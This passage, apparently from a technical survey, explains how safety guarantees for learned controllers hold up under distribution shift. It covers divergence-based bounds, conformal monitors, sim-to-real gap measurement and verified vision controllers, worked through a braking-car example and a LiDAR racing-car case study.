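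If the pilot responds wrongly in 20% of the seconds in a 40-second encounter, and encounters ending in collision contain 12 errors on average, as before, then g is 60p for an error and 35p for a correct response, with a standard deviation of 10p. Raising the error rate to 21% is a shift of 0.00031 nats per second, for which the √η term gives a 25% increase in collisions, close to the 28% from the log derivative.

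The divergence adds up to 0.012 nats over the whole encounter. If the nominal collision probability is 0.001, the worst-case probability in an ambiguity set containing every distribution of encounters within 0.012 nats of the nominal one is more than nine times as high. Assuming independent errors removes most of that increase but also excludes the case in which one pilot in five misreads the display throughout the encounter.

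### Wasserstein distance

The 1-Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move, on average, to turn the nominal distribution into the shifted one. It is the smallest average distance possible when each nominal condition θ is paired with a shifted condition θ′. If every car at a new site brakes 1 m/s² less hard, the distance is 1 m/s².

Moving the safe runs that are closest to failing creates the most failures for a given average distance. Let r(θ) be the distance from θ to the nearest failing condition. To construct the worst distribution, we move every run with r(θ) at or below a cutoff to its nearest failing condition, choosing the cutoff so that the average distance moved over all runs equals the radius ρ. The worst-case failure probability is the nominal probability that r(θ) is at or below this cutoff.

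For the braking car and a radius of 1 m/s², every car that would have braked at less than 7.08 m/s² brakes at the crash threshold of 4.878 m/s² in the worst distribution. Those cars make up 56% of the total. The next table gives the size of two shifts under all three distances and the highest crash probability within each ambiguity set.

| Distance | Size when the mean falls to 6.93 | Worst case | Size when the mean falls to 6 | Worst case |
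|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.01 nats | 0.0023 | 2 nats | 0.22 |
| Wasserstein | 0.07 m/s² | 0.062 | 1 m/s² | 0.56 |
| Total variation | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Actual crash probability | | 0.000020 | | 0.0124 |

All of these bounds are valid, but they are far above the true failure probability. For the larger shift, even the best bound is 18 times the true value. Dupuis and colleagues' bound in the previous section was 0.021 because it assumed that only the mean changes.

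### What each distance leaves out

None of the three distances depends on the direction of the shift. Means of 6 and 8 are equally far from 7, but at 8 the car crashes about twice in ten billion runs.

A KL ball can't include conditions that have zero probability under the nominal distribution. On the road where *a* is uniform between 5 and 9, every distribution within a finite KL radius stays in that range, where no car crashes, so the KL bound is always zero. Moving the range down by 0.5 makes 9.5% of cars crash, but the KL divergence from the original distribution is then infinite. Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues (2020) raise the same objection in *Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems* for a nominal distribution made up of N recorded observations, because every distribution in a KL ball around it can only repeat those N values.

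On that road, the total variation distance and the resulting bound are both 0.125, much closer to the true failure probability than the Wasserstein bound of 0.47. But total variation ignores how far conditions move. Many of the verification problems described earlier fix friction at a single value. Any change from that value, however small, has a total variation of 1, which makes both the total variation and KL approaches useless. The Wasserstein distance stays small when the change is small.

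Wasserstein distance ignores how unlikely a condition was before the shift. It also depends on units. Measuring wind in kilometres per hour instead of metres per second multiplies the distance by 3.6, while KL divergence and total variation stay the same. If both wind and friction can shift, engineers have to decide how many metres per second of wind count as much as a change of 0.1 in the friction coefficient, and that decision changes the bound.

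### Why a yes/no failure needs a margin

A very small Wasserstein shift can cause a large rise in failures. If every car brakes at exactly 4.88 m/s², each one stops with 1.6 cm to spare. If the deceleration drops by 0.01 m/s², they all crash, and the failure probability goes from 0 to 1. With a starting deceleration closer to the threshold, an arbitrarily small shift could have the same effect.

The problem also affects the original normal distribution. Within a radius of 0.0001 m/s², the worst-case crash probability is 0.00034, 31 times the nominal value, although lowering the mean by that amount would raise the nominal probability by only about 0.09%. Bartl and colleagues show that for a smooth loss, the worst case initially grows in proportion to the radius, at a rate set by the typical size of the loss's gradient. A yes/no failure has no useful gradient because it is constant on either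 side of the failure boundary and jumps at the boundary itself.

Engineers can get around this by using a safety margin h, which is zero or less when a run fails and positive otherwise. Suppose that h changes by at most L for each unit of change in the conditions (mathematicians call such a function L-Lipschitz). Pair the nominal and shifted conditions so that the average distance between them is at most ρ, and pick any positive ε. If the shifted run fails, there are two possibilities:

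1. The nominal run already had a margin of ε or less, which has probability P(h ≤ ε).
2. The nominal run had a margin above ε, so the conditions must have moved by more than ε/L. Since the average movement is at most ρ, Markov's inequality limits the probability of this to Lρ/ε.

Adding the two gives

P(failure after the shift) ≤ P(h ≤ ε) + Lρ/ε.

With a large ε, more nominal runs count as near misses, and a small ε makes the last term large, so the engineer picks the value that minimises the sum. For the braking car, let h be the deceleration minus 4.878, so that L = 1. With ρ = 0.07 and ε = 1, the bound is 0.012 + 0.071 = 0.083, which is above the exact worst case of 0.062.

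A certified set gives a margin without any simulation. Let h be the distance from θ to the edge of the set, or zero if θ is outside it. Again L = 1, and for the car the same radius gives a bound of 0.093. This is a reason to prove safety well beyond the conditions engineers expect. The extra region adds almost nothing to the nominal safety figure, but it means conditions have to move further before a failure becomes possible.

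*Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for trained networks. The expected loss rises by at most the product of ρ and two rates: how fast the loss changes with the network's output, and how fast the output changes with the network's input. Neural-network verifiers can compute an upper limit on the second rate. For a controller, though, L has to cover the whole closed loop and can become very large. If each control step enlarges a small difference by 2%, 500 steps enlarge it about 20,000-fold.

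The same paper gives a counterexample to the idea that a small shift must have a small effect. For any positive ρ, it constructs two environments whose inputs are within ρ of each other in Wasserstein distance, and a predictor that is always right in one and always wrong in the other. The predictor fails because the correct answer changes from always 0 in the first environment to always 1 in the second, not because the inputs move. The distance covers only the inputs, so it doesn't reflect this change. Gokavarapu and colleagues say they deliberately break the assumption that the relation between inputs and answers is fixed.

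Controllers face the same danger when something outside the model changes. The 0.1-second brake delay makes crashes about eight times as likely but doesn't change the distribution of decelerations, so the distance is zero under all three measures.

### Simulation-based bounds with an allowance for shift

Statistical certificates can allow for domain shift. In *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023) start from the exact binomial upper limit on the failure probability in simulation. If the true failure probability exceeds the simulated one by at most α, adding α to this limit gives a limit on the true probability at the same confidence level. After 3,000 simulated runs without a failure, the 95% limit rises from 0.001 to 0.001 + α.

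The paper also calculates how the confidence level changes if engineers don't make this allowance. Suppose a robot fails in 0.1% of simulated runs and engineers compute a 95% upper limit from 3,000 of them. By the paper's formula, if the true failure probability is 0.2%, the limit covers it only about 80% of the time. If the true probability is 0.3%, the limit covers it only about 35% of the time.

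Vincent and colleagues tested the adjusted limit on Ant, a four-legged robot in the MuJoCo physics simulator. The robot's starting state was random, and they created the shift by changing its standard deviation. They tried allowances of 0, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.15, calculated each limit 1,000 times, and estimated the true failure probability from 10,000 simulations. Whenever the true increase was within the allowance, the limit held at least as often as guaranteed.

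This confirms the mathematics but leaves open how to choose α. Vincent and colleagues measure shift with the one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the distributions of a run's total cost in simulation and in reality. This is the largest amount by which the share of runs below some cost is higher in simulation than in reality. For a yes/no failure, the distance equals the increase in failure probability, so choosing α means assuming a limit on the quantity that the certificate is supposed to limit. In the Ant experiment, the researchers knew the increase because they could simulate the shifted robot. They acknowledge that specifying α for a real system "may be challenging".

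Total variation never increases when engineers summarise a run with fewer numbers. For the braking car, it is 0.68 between the two distributions of deceleration but only 0.0124 between the two distributions of outcomes (crash or no crash). Measuring the shift closer to the outcome gives a much tighter bound, but it requires running this particular controller in the new environment.

### Conformal prediction

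Conformal prediction attaches a guaranteed error limit to any predictor, such as a monitor that predicts a robot's final safety margin partway through a run. Engineers score each of K recorded runs by subtracting the actual margin from the predicted one. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and use the one in position (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, as the limit C. If a new run comes from the same distribution, its actual margin is at least the predicted margin minus C with probability at least 1 − δ. If the monitor raises an alarm whenever this lower limit is negative, the probability that such a run ends with a negative margin and no alarm is at most δ.

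Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, describe how to adjust C when the new score comes from a shifted distribution. The method works for any f-divergence, a family that includes both total variation and KL divergence. Engineers pick a higher score than before, so that the guarantee survives the worst shift within the radius. For a total variation of ε, the formulas reduce to choosing the score at the fraction

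(1 + 1/K)(1 − δ + ε)

of the sorted list. If this fraction is greater than 1, no recorded score is high enough, C is infinite, and the certificate says nothing.

*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* is a recent application.

The method in the 2025 paper predicts whether a system will meet a requirement about where and when things happen, with a target reliability of 80%. It allows for a total variation distance of 0.142 between the distributions of scores at design time and after the shift. The adjusted method therefore uses the score at about the 94th percentile instead of the 80th. Only the adjusted method reached the 80% target in the experiment.

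With a target of 95%, the same shift would leave no finite C. Total variation has to be smaller than the failure rate being certified, so certifying one failure in a thousand runs requires a shift below 0.001. KL divergence always leaves a finite answer in principle, but certifying a failure rate of 0.001 after a shift of 0.01 nats would require a nominal failure rate of about 1.7 in 100 million, and about 60 million recorded runs to establish it.

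The radius again has to come from outside the method. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) presents two such monitors, tested on a simulated Franka robot arm, and both require a known upper limit on the shift. The limit of 0.142 applies to the distance between two sets of scores, and checking such a limit requires data from the shifted system.

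Lindemann and colleagues describe two alternatives that do not require a radius. If engineers know the likelihood ratio between the old and new conditions, they can use it to weight the recorded scores, much as they would reweight simulated runs. Adaptive conformal prediction requires no assumptions about the shift. It raises C after each error and lowers it after each success, so that the long-run error rate approaches δ. This may suit a monitor whose mistakes do little harm, but it does not bound the chance of failure in the next run.

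### Recent certificates based on Wasserstein distance

Two papers from 2026 use Wasserstein distance to certify controllers and sets of reachable states. *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* (Herceg and Antunes, 2026) uses PAC-Bayes theory to bound the expected cost of a controller drawn at random from a distribution chosen during training. The bound is the average training cost, plus a term that shrinks with more data, plus Lρ, where L measures how strongly disturbances affect the cost. For a linear system, L can be calculated from the closed-loop matrices.

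Earlier PAC-Bayes work on control used f-divergences and allowed for shift with the same constant for every controller. L, by contrast, differs between controllers, so the training procedure of Herceg and Antunes can favour those less sensitive to disturbances. They tested it on a simple system with position and velocity, over 10 time steps, with a radius of 0.08. On shifted disturbances, the limit without the Lρ term was too low for every training set size. The limit with the term held, and the resulting controllers also had lower costs.

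This experiment illustrates an advantage of Wasserstein distance over KL divergence and total variation, under which small changes at every step add up quickly. A run involves 22 random numbers, each with a standard deviation of 0.02. A shift in their means that uses the full Wasserstein radius of 0.08 has a KL divergence of 8 nats and a total variation of 0.95, so bounds based on either measure would be nearly useless.

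However, the certificate bounds a cost, not a failure probability. If every failure has a cost of at least c, dividing the bound by c gives an upper bound on the failure probability, but this is likely to be loose for rare failures. The researchers also set the radius themselves and chose a test shift that would stay within it.

Pantazis and Chong (2026), in *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees*, estimate the region that a system will occupy at each time step, using recorded trajectories. They make the regions large enough to allow for movements of up to R in each trajectory, apart from some outliers. If ε̄ is their limit on the probability that a movement of this size takes a new trajectory outside the regions, then after a Wasserstein shift of ρ, the probability of leaving them is at most

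ε̄ + ρ/R.

This is the margin argument with R as the margin. When the regions avoid all unsafe states, the same expression limits the failure probability.

In Pantazis and Chong's test, the training set had 1,000 trajectories of a system with two state variables. The shift moved the average starting state by 0.01 in each coordinate and increased the spread of the starting states and disturbances by about 5%. Across 3,000 shifted trajectories, the share that left the regions stayed below the limit for all three region shapes. They calculated the radius, 0.0243, from test distributions they chose themselves.

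The allowance can be large even for this mild shift. With R = 0.03, the size of the movements in their other experiment, ρ/R would be 0.81. Reducing it to 0.01 would require R = 2.43, whereas every starting coordinate in that experiment was within 0.6 of zero. Regions enlarged by that much would be too big to prove most systems safe.

### Estimating the distance from data

In each of these experiments, the researchers either chose the shift or could sample from the shifted system. Outside an experiment, engineers would have to estimate the distance from measurements. This is easy for a single parameter. Gokavarapu and colleagues compute the Wasserstein distance between two samples by sorting each one, pairing the values in order, and averaging the differences. Estimating the distance between the environments that the samples came from also requires an allowance for sampling error.

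That allowance makes it very hard to certify that failures are rare. Two samples of 100 decelerations from the same road would typically be about 0.09 m/s² apart. The worst-case crash probability within a Wasserstein ball of that radius is 7.6%, so the certified bound could hardly be lower even if nothing had changed. The sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so reducing it to 0.0001 m/s², where the worst-case probability is 0.034%, would take about 80 million measurements on each road.

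Measuring the shift closer to the outcome doesn't help much either. With 1,000 real runs, the sampling error in a one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is up to 0.039 at 95% confidence, so the allowance α could not safely be smaller than that. If none of those runs failed, they would directly bound the failure probability at 0.003, without a simulator or a distance.

Distances between environment parameters are more useful before a controller has run in the new environment. Friction records from a site apply to every controller that engineers might use there. Engineers can also use these records to check whether only the mean friction has changed. For the braking car, knowing that only the mean has changed improves the bound far more than the choice of distance does.

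## How much shift a guarantee tolerates

Engineers often know what failure probability they can accept before they know how the environment will change. They can use that limit to find the tolerance, which is the largest shift at which the failure probability is still acceptable.

Suppose the braking car is allowed to crash in at most one run in 10,000. If the standard deviation of its deceleration stays at 0.5 m/s², the mean must be at least 3.72 standard deviations above the crash threshold of 4.878 m/s². The lowest acceptable mean is therefore 4.878 + 3.72 × 0.5 = 6.74 m/s², which is 0.26 m/s² below the nominal 7.

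An engineer who relies on the certificate has to count every deceleration below 5 as a crash. The lowest acceptable mean is then 6.86, a fall of only 0.14. The missing 0.12 is the width of the unproved strip between 4.878 and 5. This loss is the same for every limit, so it matters most when the limit is strict. At one crash in 10,000 the certificate establishes 54% of the true tolerance, and at one in 1,000 it establishes 79%. (The Kullback–Leibler bound guarantees far less, a fall of about 0.008, because it has to allow for every other shift of the same size.)

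A guarantee's tolerance for shifts in parameter values usually looks larger than its tolerance for shifts in their distribution. The proof covers any run with a deceleration of at least 5 m/s², which is 2 m/s² below the nominal mean. But if the mean fell by nearly that much, to 5.1 m/s², a third of the runs would end in a crash.

Separate tolerances for the mean and the standard deviation can also be misleading, because each is calculated with the other parameter fixed. With the mean at 7, the standard deviation can rise from 0.5 to 0.538 before the certificate's bound on the crash probability exceeds the limit. With the standard deviation at 0.5, the mean can fall to 6.86. If both changes happen at once, the bound is 0.00027, nearly three times the limit. Engineers therefore need the whole acceptable region, which for this car is every mean μ and standard deviation σ with μ ≥ 5 + 3.72σ.

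### Searching for the smallest harmful change

Few controllers have a formula like this. Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems*, define tolerance for parameter values and use simulation to look for its limits. Their controllers learned by trial and error in a simulator and have no proof of safety. The requirements are written in signal temporal logic, a language for statements about how quantities change over time, such as "the vehicle must come to a stop in the next 3 seconds".

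Robustness is again the margin by which a run meets the requirement, so a negative value means a violation. In one test system, CarRun, a small racing car drives between two boundaries and must always stay within a set distance of the centre and below a set speed. The robustness of a run is the smallest margin to either limit at any moment.

Let δ be a list of parameter values, such as multipliers for the car's steering and speed, and let δ₀ be the nominal list. The controller tolerates δ if no possible run under δ has negative robustness, and its tolerance is the set of all such δ. A single run with negative robustness therefore rules out δ, however improbable that run is. Zhang and colleagues leave a probabilistic version to future work.

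Nobody can compute this set exactly for a neural network in a black-box simulator. Zhang and colleagues instead look for the violation closest to δ₀, on the grounds that small deviations are more likely in practice. Their search has two layers:

1. The upper layer proposes values of δ.
2. For each value, the lower layer searches for the run with the lowest robustness.
3. The upper layer combines that robustness with the distance from δ₀ and proposes new values.

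Both layers use CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that samples candidates and then concentrates around the best ones. An optional heuristic also measures how closely the worst run under δ resembles the worst run under δ₀. In CarRun, two values of δ at almost the same distance had robustness values of 0.130 and 0.125, too close to give the search much guidance. The first was the more promising direction because its run was less similar to the nominal run (0.900, compared with 0.995 for the second).

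For comparison, Zhang and colleagues ran existing tools that search over parameters and runs together, using a single score that adds distance and robustness. Every method had three attempts of 10,000 simulations each. Each table cell gives the number of violations found and the normalised distance of the closest one.

| System | One layer | Two layers | Two layers with heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
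| Pole on a cart | 90; 0.300 | 69; 0.285 | 79; 0.256 |
| Lunar lander | none | 74; 0.026 | 84; 0.020 |
| Car on a circular track | 11; 0.143 | 22; 0.102 | 57; 0.068 |
| CarRun | 25; 0.191 | 68; 0.161 | 109; 0.156 |
| Adaptive cruise control | not possible | 43; 0.110 | 110; 0.138 |
| Water tank | 300; 0.299 | 54; 0.296 | 45; 0.319 |

The two-layer search found a closer violation than the one-layer search wherever the two could be compared. With the heuristic, the closest violation found was nearer in four systems and further away in the other two. With only three attempts per method, the smaller differences could be due to chance.

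The lunar lander shows why a failed search proves nothing. The one-layer search found no violation in 30,000 simulations, yet with the same budget the two-layer search found one closer to nominal than in any other system. An engineer with only the first result might have taken the least tolerant of the six controllers for the most tolerant. (The comparison between systems is rough, because the distances depend on how each system's parameters are scaled.)

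If 30,000 independent random runs had produced no failures, engineers could at least have concluded with 95% confidence that the failure probability was no more than 0.0001. A search doesn't support even that conclusion, because its runs depend on earlier results.

A violation gives an upper limit on the tolerance, and a proof gives a lower limit. For the braking car, the proof shows that the deceleration can fall by 2 m/s² from 7 without a crash, and a good search would find crashes just beyond a fall of 2.122 m/s². Better searching can lower the upper limit, but raising the lower limit takes a better proof. For the car on the circular track, better searching reduced the smallest shift known to cause a violation from 0.143 to 0.068.

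### Mapping the acceptable region

To map the whole region, engineers can simulate a few settings and estimate the rest with a statistical model. In *Robust Super-Level Set Estimation using Gaussian Processes*, Zanette, Zhang and Kochenderfer (2018) use a Gaussian process, which treats results at nearby settings as correlated, to calculate a predicted value m and a standard deviation s for each unsimulated setting. They accept a setting if m − 1.96s is above a threshold t, which means that, under the model, the setting has at least a 97.5% chance of meeting the threshold.

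The method next simulates the setting with the largest expected growth in the accepted region. A small bonus for uncertain settings keeps it from sampling the same place indefinitely. Two older methods that Zanette and colleagues tested sample settings where it is still unclear which side of the threshold they fall on, so they spread their early samples more widely and confirm less of the region when few simulations are available.

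In one example, Zanette and colleagues estimated how precise the sensors of an aircraft collision-avoidance system need to be. They varied the standard deviations of the noise in the other aircraft's relative angle and heading. For each pair of values, they simulated 500 encounters and estimated the probability y of a near mid-air collision. They then modelled −log(y/(1 − y)), which rises as the system gets safer, and started the search from perfect sensors.

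The threshold was t = 1, which corresponds to a near-collision probability of 27%. This is enough to demonstrate the method but far from any acceptable safety level. A limit of 0.0001 would require a threshold of 9.2, and at that failure rate, 500 encounters would include no near-collision 95% of the time. When that happens, the estimate of y is zero and its transformed value is infinite. Engineers would therefore need importance sampling or splitting at every setting before they could use the Gaussian process.

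The map is also less certain than a certificate. The 97.5% figure depends on the Gaussian process describing the system correctly, and it applies to each setting separately, so a large accepted region may well contain some mistakes. Zanette and colleagues prove that their method would eventually sample every point on a grid any number of times, but this is little help with only 20 simulations, the limit in their car-braking example.

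A verified controller reduces the range of settings that engineers have to simulate, because any setting where the probability of leaving the certified set is below the limit is acceptable without simulation. For the braking car, they only have to simulate settings where μ is below 5 + 3.72σ.

### Adding the model's error to the proof

Engineers can also make a guarantee tolerate more shift. If the model leaves something out, they can measure the resulting error, add it to the model as a disturbance of limited size, and prove safety for every disturbance within that limit.

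The braking car loses 2 metres to a brake delay that the model omits. Allowing for this loss moves the edge of the certified set from 5 to 5.13 m/s² and reduces the tolerated fall in the mean from 0.14 to 0.01 m/s². If engineers could only establish that the loss was at most 2.5 metres, the edge would move to 5.19 m/s², and the certificate could not guarantee the limit of one crash in 10,000 even at the nominal mean. The same margin has to cover both the model's error and any change in the road, so a looser bound on the error leaves less of it for changes in the road.

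Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, measured the error on real robots. They put the robot in a random state, gave it a random command, and compared its position and heading one model step later with the model's prediction. They took the largest difference across all trials as the gap. By the same argument as for statistical certificates, 600 trials on small wheeled robots let them state with 95% confidence that at least 99.5% of single steps stay within the gap. With 100 trials on a four-legged robot, they could state this for at least 97% of steps.

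They then added random disturbances up to the size of the gap to the model and tested controllers in simulation until one had a success probability of at least 99%, again with 95% confidence. On hardware, the chosen controllers succeeded in all 40 runs with the wheeled robots and all 10 with the four-legged one. At 95% confidence, those runs alone are consistent with failure probabilities of up to 7% for the wheeled robots and 26% for the four-legged one.

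The guarantee for single steps does not carry over to whole runs. If each step stays within the gap with probability 99.5%, independently, then 63% of 200-step runs contain at least one step outside it. Keeping that share below 1% would require about 60,000 trials instead of 600. The trials also have to sample states and commands from the distribution that occurs in use, and a controller that spends most of its time near obstacles produces a different distribution. Because Akella and colleagues drew the disturbances at random, their simulations would rarely include a persistent error, such as a constant pull to one side.

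Describing the gap with a single number can be very conservative. For the wheeled robots, that number was 0.198, on a scale that combines metres and radians. Most of the error presumably came from heading, but the disturbance can still shift the position by the full 0.198 m, even though the robots can drive at most 0.0066 m in one step.

### Gaps that depend on the situation

A simulation-gap function limits the difference between a simple mathematical model and a detailed simulator separately for each state and command. Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, compute this difference at a grid of states and commands and train a neural network whose output stays above every computed value. To cover the points between grid points, they add a margin equal to the grid spacing multiplied by the fastest rates at which the difference and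 the network's output can change.

This gives a limit for every state and command, as long as those rates are correct. Sangeerth and Jagtap limit the network's rate during training, but they estimate the rate for the difference from a finite number of simulations. If the true difference has a sharp peak between grid points, for example because a wheel slips only at one speed, the guarantee can fail.

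They tested the method on a wheeled robot that had to reach a target in a 3 m by 3 m area. With a controller designed for the mathematical model alone, the robot hit an obstacle in the Gazebo simulator. After they added the gap function and designed a new controller, the robot reached the target. In the PyBullet simulator, a pendulum left its permitted range with a controller designed for the model alone, but stayed inside it with one designed using the gap function.

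The robot experiment took about a day and a half of data collection and computation. The network's own limit on the error was up to 0.11 m per step, and the formula for the margin adds about 0.2 m, so the total can slightly exceed the 0.3 m that the robot travels in one step at full speed. Halving the margin would require halving the grid spacing in two position coordinates and two command coordinates, which takes 16 times as many simulations.

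This method assumes the simulator always responds the same way to the same command, and a controller can fail when it does not. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) ran a controller designed with an earlier gap function for a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, in a simulator with random variation. The robot collided in 44 of 1,000 runs from the same starting position. The researchers then repeated each measurement 1,000 times, bounded the difference between the model and the simulator's average response, and designed a new controller, which had no collisions in 1,000 runs. From that starting position, the failure probability fell from about 4.4% to at most 0.3% at 95% confidence.

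The formal guarantee is weaker than that result. It covers only the robot's average path, with a stated probability of 95.95%. If half the runs veered left into one obstacle and half veered right into another, the average path would pass safely between them even though every run crashed. Sangeerth and colleagues plan to extend the guarantee to individual paths. The stated probability is also uncertain, because putting the paper's printed variance limits into its own formula yields only about 57%.

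Collecting the data took 8.7 hours, and the optimisation took 5 seconds.

### Proofs over generated images

Some shifts are hard to describe as a disturbance of limited size. Fog, for example, changes nearly every pixel of a camera image, but in a coordinated way. A proof that allowed each pixel to change independently by as much as fog changes it would have to cover a vast number of images that no camera would produce.

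Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, instead learn the change from examples. They train a generator, a neural network that takes an image and a short list of numbers z and produces a changed image, with z controlling the amount or kind of fog. They then connect the generator to the network under test and try to prove that the tested network's answer stays correct for every z of size at most r.

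Most image generators end in a layer of S-shaped functions, which verifiers handle poorly. Wu and colleagues first enclose each curve between two straight lines. If the verifier finds a counterexample that the real curves rule out, they add a bent line that excludes it and try again. For one pair of networks tested on sheared (slanted) digits, this refinement raised the average r they could certify from 0.139 to 0.157, and the average time from 8 to 84 seconds.

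The tests used image classifiers, not controllers. The table shows how many of 100 correctly classified images had a proof that succeeded within 20 minutes.

| Change | r = 0.1 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, handwritten digits | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Shear, handwritten digits | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| Rotation, handwritten digits | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| Fog, small colour photographs | 84 | 64 | 11 |

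Tolerance to brightness falls slowly, while tolerance to shear nearly disappears between r = 0.1 and r = 0.2. These counts are lower limits, because a proof attempt that runs out of time leaves the question open. The generator sets the scale of r, so an r of 0.1 may not represent the same amount of change for fog as for shear, and it doesn't translate directly into metres of visibility.

Ordinary test accuracy was a poor guide to how much shift a guarantee tolerated. Two training methods produced classifiers with 79% and 80% accuracy on generated shear, but at r = 0.1 the proof succeeded for 37% of images with one and 74% with the other. A third method, which used the generator during training, reached 87%. Training for a particular shift helped a great deal, but it requires knowing the shift in advance and having examples of it.

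In *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) certify a safety probability for controllers that steer from camera images. Their generator produces an image from the vehicle's state and ten random numbers, which stand for lighting, road texture and similar conditions. They draw 2,000 starting states and, for each one, use the verifier α,β-CROWN to compute a set containing every state the vehicle could reach within a set number of steps, whatever the ten numbers are. The certified safety probability is the share of starting states for which this set is safe, minus an allowance for sampling error.

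This certificate still holds if the lighting conditions occur at different rates, provided that the generator can produce all of them, but not if the distribution of starting states changes. Even if all 2,000 starting states pass, the paper's allowance for sampling error limits the certified probability to 97% at 95% confidence. The exact binomial limit for 2,000 successes would raise this to 99.85%. To certify a failure probability of 0.0001, engineers would need to verify about 30,000 starting states with the exact limit, or 184 million with the paper's limit.

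Ma and colleagues also trained their controllers to be easier to verify, by penalising wide bounds on the states that the vehicle could reach. They tested the controllers on simulated aircraft taxiing, lane following and drone flight, and on a model car in a miniature city. The certified probabilities were higher than with three earlier training methods. The tests used small greyscale images, 8 by 16 pixels for the ground vehicles and 64 by 64 for the drone.

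The proof requires that the generator can produce an image within a fixed distance of the real one for every vehicle state and every real lighting condition. Ma and colleagues checked this by searching for the best match to each image in a test set and averaging the errors. The average fell as they gave the generator more random numbers, but it can be low even if a few matches are very bad. If low sun blinds the camera in one image out of 10,000, the average error hardly changes, but the proof does not cover that image.

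Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, avoid this weakness by replacing the learned generator with explicit geometry. They divide the scene into objects, such as the two arms of a jointed pendulum, and specify how each one moves or rotates in the image as the state changes. For a range of arm angles, they compute bounds on every pixel's value and pass these through the controller and the equations of motion. The resulting set is guaranteed to contain every state the system can reach, for any scene that follows the specified geometry.

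The paper demonstrates the method on three standard control problems with simple drawn scenes. Its analysis covers changes in position and angle and, according to the paper, could include brightness and contrast. Fog and snow can't be described as simply, so a proof that covers bad weather still depends on a learned generator and on how well its training images represent the weather.

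## Verified models and simulators that disagree

A proof about a controller applies to a mathematical model, but engineers usually train and test the controller in a simulator and then run it on a real machine. The model-to-simulation gap is a difference between the mathematical model and the simulator, such as a brake delay that only the simulator includes. The simulation-to-reality gap is a difference between the simulator and the real machine in its surroundings. *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports an example of the second gap, in which controllers trained on an inaccurate model did well in simulation but failed in physical experiments. Controllers trained on an accurate model coped with disturbances and small modelling errors.

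Either gap can cause failures inside the certified set, where the bound from the earlier decomposition assumes none occur. Two case studies let us examine the gaps separately. In the first, on a racing car, the proof and the simulator used the same equations, and the problems came from real sensors. In the second, on highway driving, all the tests ran in a simulator that differed from the model used in the proof.

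### A racing car with faulty laser readings

*Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019) verified neural networks that steer a one-tenth-scale racing car through a hallway with right-angle turns. The car's only sensor is a LiDAR, which measures distances with laser rays. Each network converts 21 of these distances into a steering angle ten times a second. The throttle is constant, and the car reaches about 2.4 m/s.

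The model has two parts. One describes how the car's position, speed and heading change, assuming the wheels don't slip sideways. The other calculates each laser reading from the geometry of the hallway. If a wall is d metres away and a ray meets it at an angle φ from the perpendicular, the reading is d/cos φ, up to a maximum of 5 m. Near a corner, a small change in the car's position can change which wall a ray hits, and the verification tool, Verisig, has to follow each possibility separately. Verisig could handle about 40 rays, whereas a full scan has 1,081.

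Ivanov and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train 12 networks, six with the DDPG algorithm and six with TD3, a later version designed to make training more stable. Each network had 21 inputs and two layers of 64 or 128 neurons. They wanted to prove that a car starting anywhere in a 20 cm strip in the middle of the hallway would stay at least 0.3 m from the walls for 7 seconds, long enough to take one turn.

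Verisig split the strip into intervals 0.5 cm wide and enclosed all the runs from each one. If the enclosing sets grew too large to prove anything, the researchers tried again with intervals of 0.2 cm and then 0.1 cm. Seven of the 12 networks passed. Narrower intervals require much more computation. The two DDPG networks that passed took about 115 hours of processor time each, compared with 42 to 96 hours for the five TD3 networks.

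The researchers then drove the real car in a hallway with the same dimensions. Some surfaces there reflected the laser, and a reflected ray gives the same reading as open space. For example, a ray perpendicular to a wall 0.75 m from the car should read 0.75 m, but it reads 5 m if it is reflected. The model doesn't include reflections, so the proof doesn't cover runs in which they occur.

Each controller drove the car for ten runs with most of the reflective surfaces covered and ten with them uncovered. The table shows the number of runs in which the car did not hit a wall.

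| Controllers | Verification result | Safe runs, reflections covered | Safe runs, reflections uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 trained with TD3 | Proved with 0.5 cm intervals | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| 2 trained with DDPG | Proved with 0.2 cm intervals | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| 4 trained with DDPG | No proof with 0.1 cm intervals | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| 1 trained with TD3 | The tool crashed | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
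| All 12 | | 109 of 120 | 76 of 120 |

With the reflective surfaces covered, the verified controllers crashed in 6 of 70 runs (9%), although in the model they never come within 0.3 m of a wall. Ivanov and colleagues attribute these crashes to laser faults that they could not eliminate. Uncovering the surfaces raised the failure rate to 37%.

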